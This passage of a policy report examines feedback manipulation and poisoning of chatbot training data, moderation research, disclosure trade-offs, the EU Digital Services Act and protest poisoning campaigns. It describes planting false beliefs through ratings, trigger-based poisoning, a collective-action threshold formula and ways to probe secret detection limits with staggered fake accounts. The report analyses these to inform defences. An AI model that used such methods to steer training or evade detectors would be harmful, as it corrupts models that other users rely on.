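More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, which summarises the paper, reports that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection at the time. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024), a memo on US policy, argues that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws.

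Two arrangements since then have brought partial progress, but neither was written with dishonest ratings in mind. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, launched a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which gives companies standard wording for authorising AI testing and legally protecting the testers. CyberScoop reports that it builds on the US Department of Justice's decision four years earlier to stop seeking criminal charges over good-faith security research. Adoption is voluntary, and Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* notes that it covers only systems the adopting organisation owns or controls. Anthropic's new policy allows security research within an authorised bug bounty or disclosure programme, and offers verification for some work in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

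Research on feedback needs its own rules because it can affect people who never agreed to take part. A jailbreak usually changes only the researcher's own conversation. If the MIT team had used ratings to plant false claims about wags in a live product, strangers would have received those claims despite the team's good intentions. Sellers may also call themselves researchers once a company catches them.

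Registration in advance would deal with both problems. A researcher could tell the developer which accounts they planned to use, how many ratings they would give and what they hoped the model would learn. They could choose something harmless to teach it, such as an invented animal. The developer would keep those ratings out of the public model and train a private copy on them. Researchers who registered after being flagged would get no protection.

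If the developer holds the list of registered accounts, it can't fairly test whether its detectors would have found them, and it can refuse to register its critics. An independent body, such as a university, could hold the list instead. It would remove those accounts' ratings before each round of training, reveal the accounts once the detectors had run, and ask the developer to lift any bans. That would work for a model retrained every few months, but hardly for one that learns from its users every five hours.

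## Explanations, secret penalties and protest: studies of how users react

A developer that discounts users' ratings or penalises their accounts also has to decide what to tell those users. No published experiment seems to have tested how chatbot users react when they are told about such measures, or when they aren't told and find out later. The closest data come from online communities, where moderators remove posts and sometimes explain why.

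### Do explanations prevent further offences?

Most of this research is about Reddit, a site made up of thousands of discussion communities with volunteer moderators. Using a sample of 32 million posts, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, linked moderators' explanations for removals to what the same users did next. Users who received explanations had lower odds of having a later post removed, and the difference was about the same whether the explanation came from a bot or a person. The study was observational, so part of the difference may come from how moderators chose whom to write to. A moderator is more likely to explain a rule to a confused newcomer than to an obvious spammer, and the newcomer would probably have behaved better anyway.

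Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019) surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after moderators had removed one of their posts, and reported the results in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, 37% did not understand the reason for it, and 29% expressed some frustration. Users who had read the community's guidelines or received an explanation were more likely to think the removal fair and to post again. An AI developer would want users who made an honest mistake to return, but not a seller with a network of fake accounts.

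Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, followed 9.3 million Reddit users after 11.8 million moderation notices posted between 2021 and 2025. They estimated how likely each user was to have censored themselves or resisted. Self-censorship meant posting far less than before: someone who went from 18 posts in a month to three would get a probability of about 50%. Resistance meant that moderators kept removing an unusually large share of the user's posts. Compliance was whatever remained, calculated as

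(1 − probability of self-censorship) × (1 − probability of resistance)

Notices from bots led to the most compliance and the least self-censorship. Notices from a shared moderator account, which hides which moderator made the decision, led to the most self-censorship. Resistance hardly differed between the three kinds of sender, because most users in every group had no further posts removed. Bots may have done better partly because they handle offences such as badly formatted titles, which are easier to correct than rudeness.

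The wording of the notice mattered less consistently. Long explanations reduced resistance to routine removals but could backfire when the violation was serious. Zhou and colleagues tested 480 combinations of wording and circumstance, and only 33 remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests, so a developer should treat these findings as hypotheses to test. The study also can't show whether an explanation is better than silence, because every user in it had received a notice. It would also count users who learned to break the rules without getting caught as compliant, and this flaw, though minor in a study of Reddit posts, is serious for anyone applying the results to manipulators.

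Other studies give better evidence of cause and effect. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019) examined ChangeMyView, a debating community on Reddit where moderators often take a while to remove a comment. Because some users keep posting in the meantime, the researchers could separate the effect of the removal from the effect of having written something bad and perhaps regretted it. Removal reduced rule-breaking in the short term, but they found no evidence that it improved users' behaviour in other ways.

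In a randomised trial, Twitter prompted users to reconsider before sending a reply that its software flagged as offensive. Users deleted 9% of these replies and revised 22%, according to a summary by Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues (2024) in *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms*. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports that the prompt also reduced later offensive tweeting. The same paper describes two randomised trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a neighbourhood social network, in which filtering offensive content limited who saw it but did not change how people behaved.

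Of the studies here, the Nextdoor result comes closest to testing discounting. If it carries over, a developer who silently discounts bad ratings should expect to protect the model but not to change the rater's behavior. That is fine for sellers, whom nobody expects to reform, but careless users might have given more careful ratings after a short prompt.

### Penalties that users don't know about

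Secret restrictions are harder to study, because people who don't know about a penalty can't describe it and people who think they have one may be wrong. *Shedding Light on Shadowbanning* (Nicholas, 2022), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, found that nearly one in ten American social media users believed that a platform had secretly restricted them in the past year. The figure counts suspected restrictions, and some of these users had probably just written posts that other people didn't find interesting.

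Participants in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) widely agreed that a lack of transparency erodes users' trust. One doubted that moderation could be called successful "when most users have no knowledge of it". Another complained that TikTok often cites its Community Guidelines without saying which rule a user has broken, and that nobody knows what happens after they press the appeal button. Manipulators learn from such a vague notice that they have been detected, but honest users can't tell what to correct, so the notice may be worse than a full explanation or none at all.

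Explanations also influence people who weren't penalised. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) analysed 85.5 million posts in two Reddit communities and found that users who saw moderators explain why someone else's post was removed later posted more. They may have felt more confident about what the rules allowed. Secret penalties lose this benefit because bystanders see no explanation.

### What carries over to a private chat

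Chatbot users do not see each other's ratings or a moderator's replies to those ratings, so a developer who wanted to teach people how to rate would have to tell each user separately.

Reddit users also have a good chance of discovering that a post was removed, because they can log out and look for it. People who rate a chatbot's answers have no similar check. One rating among millions makes no visible difference even when the developer counts it in full, so users can't tell whether their ratings were ignored or just outnumbered. A developer can therefore discount ratings in secret almost indefinitely, but it has no easy way to reassure an honest user who suspects it of doing so.

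Telling users that their rating looked dishonest is much more insulting than telling them that their post's title needs a question mark, because a rating is an opinion, while a removed post has usually broken a rule that its author can read. Users' reasons for giving feedback suggest that many would take the accusation badly. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 152 people who had sent ChatGPT written comments and asked them why they did it. The most common main reason was to contribute to AI development, followed by commenting on their own use of the product, reporting faults and suggesting features. Social or ethical concerns came last among the listed reasons. These people saw themselves as volunteers helping to improve a product. People who only press the thumbs buttons may care less, but Cooper and Zafiroglu didn't ask them.

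Only 11.2% of the 152 volunteers, or about 17 people, said they had heard back from OpenAI, though most of those were satisfied with the response. Almost half neither agreed nor disagreed that the company had dealt with the reason for their feedback. If users already expect no answer, not telling them that their feedback is being discounted won't change much for them. But an accusation could then be the first message a volunteer ever gets from the company about their feedback.

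The Reddit findings should therefore apply best to people who rate carelessly or misunderstand the buttons. For example, someone who gives a thumbs-down to every correct refusal might stop if the developer explained that the button is for bad answers, not unwelcome ones. A seller already knows that the developer disapproves, so the same explanation would only alert them to change accounts.

### The dilemma of disclosure

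The more a developer reveals about how it detects manipulation, the easier detection is to avoid. Suppose it ignores any account that gives ten or more one-sided ratings on the same product, and a manipulator needs to have 200 ratings counted. If the developer publishes the limit, the manipulator can give nine ratings from each of 23 accounts. If the limit is secret, a cautious manipulator might give only three per account and need 67 accounts. An incautious one might give 20 from each of ten accounts and not find out that all 200 were ignored.

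Telling people about their penalties can reveal the limit that triggers them, even if the developer never publishes it. If notices are immediate, a manipulator can open an account and keep rating the product until a notice arrives, say, after the tenth rating. Warner and colleagues heard similar worries in design workshops about an imagined phone keyboard that warns people about toxic messages as they type. The 18 participants included moderators, experts on online hate, and users who regretted sending abusive messages. The discussions suggested that some users would treat the warning as a score to beat or use it to manipulate the underlying model. Nobody built the keyboard, so these abuses are plausible, but the workshops couldn't measure how often they would happen.

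Warner and colleagues also placed users on a scale from those who don't realise they are being offensive to those who are determined and organised. A message that helps the first group also informs the second, so how much a developer should disclose depends on who receives the message. A developer whose detection has a precision of around 50% doesn't know which kind of user that is.

Secrecy can also make it harder for developers to correct mistakes. A filter might wrongly discard a user's corrections to a chatbot's advice about a medicine. If the user knew, they could point to a reliable source, and the developer could then fix both the answer and the filter.

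### Telling users part of it

A developer could publish the rule and keep the detector secret. The 2026 paper summarizes an earlier trial on Nextdoor, in which showing a single screen of guidelines to people joining a community reduced the number of comments that others reported. A chatbot developer could state in one sentence beside the thumbs buttons that ratings should reflect what the user thinks of the answer. This wouldn't help manipulators, who already know it. The developer could add that it doesn't count every rating. That would remove much of the deception in discounting ratings silently, but a user whose ratings it wrongly ignored would still not know to object.

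Developers could also delay the notices. If notices went out once a month, a manipulator could no longer find the limit with a single account in an afternoon. They could still open 20 accounts, give one rating from the first, two from the second and so on up to 20, and wait to see which ones got a notice. At the assumed price of $1 for an account with a phone number, this would cost $20 and take a month. Delay is therefore weak protection unless the developer also changes the limit from month to month, so that the manipulator only learns a limit that no longer applies. In the ChangeMyView study, the improvement followed the removal and not the offence, so a month's delay probably also means another month of careless ratings from people who would have responded to an earlier notice.

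There is no point in delaying notice of a ban, because the user finds out as soon as they try to log in. Withholding the reason at that point hides very little from someone who did manipulate the model, and it punishes anyone banned by mistake a second time.

Publishing totals would help outsiders more than individual users. A company could report how many ratings it discounted, for what broad reasons, in which languages, and how many it restored after a review. Anthropic already publishes totals for bans, but not the reasons for them. A manipulator would learn almost nothing from the fact that a company ignored 3% of ratings. But if the figure were 2% for English and 9% for Finnish, Finnish users would have good reason to ask whether the filter handled their language correctly.

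Totals are only as reliable as the company's judgement of its own mistakes, which is the argument for letting outsiders audit the system. An auditor could investigate a random sample of 400 discounted accounts. If 60 turned out to belong to honest users, about 15% of flagged accounts would be false positives, give or take 3.5 percentage points. The auditor would find it as hard as the developer does to judge intent from clicks, but could ask the account holders why they rated as they did. If the developer asked, it would reveal that it had flagged them. An auditor could avoid this by including a few hundred unflagged accounts and asking everyone the same questions.

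Each of these measures covers something the others miss. A public rule, a general statement that not every rating counts, and an outside audit seem enough when a developer only discounts a user's ratings. If the developer restricts the account in any way, the user needs a specific reason and someone to appeal to, even if a few manipulators learn something from the explanation.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

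The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, covers services that store users' content. If a service restricts a user's content or suspends their account because it considers the content illegal or against its terms, it must give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts, the rule applied, whether software was involved in the decision, and how to challenge it. Reducing a post's visibility counts as a restriction, so the Act largely rules out shadow banning. Services don't have to give reasons for restricting deceptive commercial content in high volumes, presumably because spammers would learn from them.

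Online platforms (services that spread users' content to the public) must also let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision, and they can't rely on software alone to answer complaints. The smallest companies are exempt from these additional duties.

The Act's rule on misuse is the closest legal model for dishonest feedback. If someone frequently submits clearly unfounded notices of illegal content or complaints about a platform's decisions, the platform must warn them and then stop processing their notices and complaints for a reasonable period. This is temporary discounting after a warning, and the person can otherwise keep using the service. The platform has to consider the number of unfounded notices, their share of all the person's notices, how serious the misuse was and, where possible, the person's intent. The share matters because someone who sent 30 bad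 notices out of 3,000 may simply be diligent, which is probably not the case if they sent 30 out of 31. The platform also has to explain its policy in its terms, with examples.

Probably none of this applies to a thumbs-down in a private chat. The public can't see the rating, so the developer has no visibility to reduce, and a chatbot that answers one person at a time doesn't spread that person's content to others. Banning someone over their ratings is closer to what the Act covers, because the duty to give reasons extends to suspended accounts, but it is unclear whether a chatbot is the kind of service that has this duty.

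Anthropic considers its chatbot partly covered by the EU Digital Services Act. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), which covers May to December 2025, applies to "some aspects" of Claude.ai, but the overview doesn't list them. The overview describes how Anthropic and its search provider block web addresses with illegal content, which suggests that web search is one of them. It also mentions action against accounts that break the rules, but not ratings. European users who think a company has wrongly ignored their feedback probably can't rely on the Act, though a developer could still adopt its procedure voluntarily.

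### Protest by deletion and by poisoning

Some people interfere with training data as a protest and, unlike the usual manipulator, want the company to notice. In May 2024 Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, announced a deal that gave OpenAI access to its content. Some users deleted their answers or replaced them with protest messages. The site restored the originals and suspended accounts. One protester, a game developer, published the notice of his seven-day suspension. Tom's Hardware reported the episode under a headline about the site banning users en masse.

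Stack Overflow had an argument against defacing answers that a chatbot developer would not have. Its users had agreed to license their answers permanently, and other programmers relied on them, so defacing a good answer hurt readers who had nothing to do with the OpenAI deal. The protesters' argument was that they had written the answers for other programmers, without pay, and nobody had asked them about OpenAI. They weren't lying, because a protest message in place of an answer is obvious to anyone who reads it, including the people who clean training data.

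A movement that began in 2026 does rely on deception. The Register reported in January on Poison Fountain, a project that asked website owners to add links leading AI companies' crawlers (programs that collect web pages) to corrupted material, such as computer code with subtle errors. The organisers regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and said they wanted to damage it. They were encouraged by Souly and colleagues' finding that a few hundred planted documents can be enough to corrupt a model. But those documents relied on a secret trigger phrase, whereas faulty code is mixed in with a huge amount of working code and should be much easier to dilute. Website owners who take part also can't tell whether a company's filters discarded the material.

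A company that trains on ratings should respond differently to the two protests. Users who withdraw their data, or plainly mark it as a protest, are taking back something they gave voluntarily, and the company loses little by letting them. Supplying convincing errors could harm whoever later runs the code, so a developer has good reason to discard everything that a person who does this has contributed, whatever it thinks of the cause. Penalizing accounts would have little effect on a movement whose members work through their own websites.

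### How small a group can be

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) developed a theory of such campaigns in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*. They imagine that a company trains a model on everyone's data, and that a group of people each change their own data according to a shared plan. In one plan, every member adds the same unusual signal to their text, such as a rare character, and attaches the same label. The group succeeds if the model learns to give that label to any text that contains the signal.

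Let α be the group's share of the training examples, and ξ the share of other people's examples that happen to contain the signal. In the simplest case, where the model learns the most common label for each input, the group is certain to succeed if

α > (1 − α)ξ

because its examples then outnumber all the others with that signal, even if every one of those has a different label. If one ordinary example in 10,000 contains the signal, a set of a million has about 100 of them, and a group that supplies slightly more than 100 examples wins with about 0.01% of the data. The researchers also trained a language model more than 2,000 times on tens of thousands of freelancers' CVs, with the task of predicting the person's skills. The results closely matched the theory, and very small groups had a lot of control.

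The theory fits the MIT experiments, in which nobody else was rating answers about wags. In the theory, however, members write both the text and the label. People who rate a chatbot write only the prompt, so they would probably need more examples.

Groups that want to change something common need far more ratings. Suppose users have given a million ratings to long answers and 60% are favourable. Campaigners who prefer short answers would need more than 200,000 extra thumbs-downs to reverse the majority. They would struggle to get that many without wide support or many fake accounts, and the developer can check for fake accounts.

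### Is coordinated downvoting abuse?

An organisation might ask its supporters to give a thumbs-down whenever a chatbot does something they object to, such as ending every answer with a question. If the supporters have one account each and think those answers are worse, this isn't feedback manipulation by the definition used here, because the ratings reflect their views. Their coordination might still be a kind of abuse.

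The best argument that a campaign is abuse is that it changes who rates, and developers use ratings to estimate what all their users want. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, of whom 50,000 dislike the closing questions and the rest like them. If 1% of each group rates, the developer gets 500 thumbs-downs and 9,500 thumbs-ups, and correctly estimates that 5% of users are unhappy. If a campaign persuades a fifth of the unhappy users to rate, there are 10,000 thumbs-downs, and a small minority looks like a majority. The total is then misleading even though every rating is sincere, and the other 950,000 users may lose something they liked.

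Organisers will also find it hard to keep a campaign's ratings sincere. Some supporters will downvote answers without reading them, and some will ask questions they don't care about to have something to downvote. If the organisers are angry with the company in general, members may start marking down answers they think are good. Those ratings are manipulation even if the organisers announce the campaign publicly.

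On the other side, organising people who agree with each other is normal politics. Petitioners ask for signatures and parties remind their supporters to vote, and neither makes the result illegitimate. Users also have few other ways to be heard. Cooper and Zafiroglu argue that ChatGPT's interface discourages group feedback and discussion between users, which leaves each person to judge single answers alone. They want companies to discuss with the public what these systems are for. Until that happens, coordinated rating may be the only collective feedback that reaches the training data. A company that could ban people for it would also be judging its own critics.

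The two sides disagree mainly about whether a rating is a measurement, which a campaign would distort, or a vote, where campaigning is a normal part of the process. Developers have mostly treated ratings as measurements, and the buttons come with no promise of a vote. That justifies correcting the numbers but not penalising anyone. In the example, the developer could ask a random sample of users what they think of the closing questions. If about 5% disliked them, it could give each of the 10,000 thumbs-downs a weight of 0.05, so that they count as 500, as they would have without the campaign. Pollsters correct in much the same way for groups that are unusually keen to answer.

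The developer should also treat the campaign as evidence of what its participants want. Ten thousand people who bother to complain may care much more than the majority does, and a setting that turns off the questions would satisfy them without making the model worse for anyone else.

### How a rule about cruelty became a ban

A developer that bans dishonest ratings has to expect that most users will learn of the rule from a headline. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update*, published on 8 October 2026, shows how this can happen. Most of the announcement covered subjects such as influence operations, elections and AI that controls physical equipment. The new policy also forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models", because Anthropic is unsure whether they have moral status.

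Anthropic wrote that the rule was for "extreme cases" in which people are repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose. Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*, and CBS News, in *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*, reported that the rule exempted ordinary frustration, pushback, dark fiction and research. It was enforced mainly by having the model end the conversation, which some Claude models had been able to do since August 2025. When Anthropic introduced this feature, it called ending a conversation a last resort after several refusals and attempts to change the subject. It has not published how often conversations end this way.

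Many outlets put "bans" in the headline, which is accurate if the word refers to the behaviour. Kimmins (2026) applied it to the people in a short Daily Beast item, *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot*. Kimmins told readers that they risked "getting booted", then added that ending conversations remained the main tool. CubicleZombie (2026) mentioned possible account restrictions in a Slashdot post, *Anthropic Bans Cruelty Toward Claude*. The A.V. Club's *Anthropic updates policies to outlaw "abusing" its imaginary friends* treated the idea as a joke.

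Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, instead told readers of Android Authority that the wording did not explicitly mention banning users. That is true of the sentence about cruelty, but the general penalties listed elsewhere in the policy, up to the loss of the account, apply to this rule too. The Daily Beast's headline therefore presented something Anthropic can do as what it mainly does. Anthropic made this possible by attaching its full range of penalties to a narrow rule. Sood's source for how the rule would be enforced was a reply on X, which most users will never see.

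The rule doesn't cover ratings, so a user can press thumbs-down on every answer without breaking it. Somebody who saw only the headline might not know that, and might hesitate to tell Claude that an answer was terrible. Nobody has measured whether the coverage reduced critical feedback. If it did, it would mainly have deterred honest critics, because people who are cruel for fun are less likely to be put off.

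A rule about dishonest ratings would carry a greater risk of this kind, because it would be about the thumbs buttons themselves. "Company bans users for downvoting" is an easy headline to write. The developer could make it harder to write by stating in the rule that users may rate any answer as harshly as they like, and that the usual penalty, if the company concludes that someone is rating to mislead it, is to stop counting their ratings. It could reserve bans for fake accounts and state that in a separate rule.
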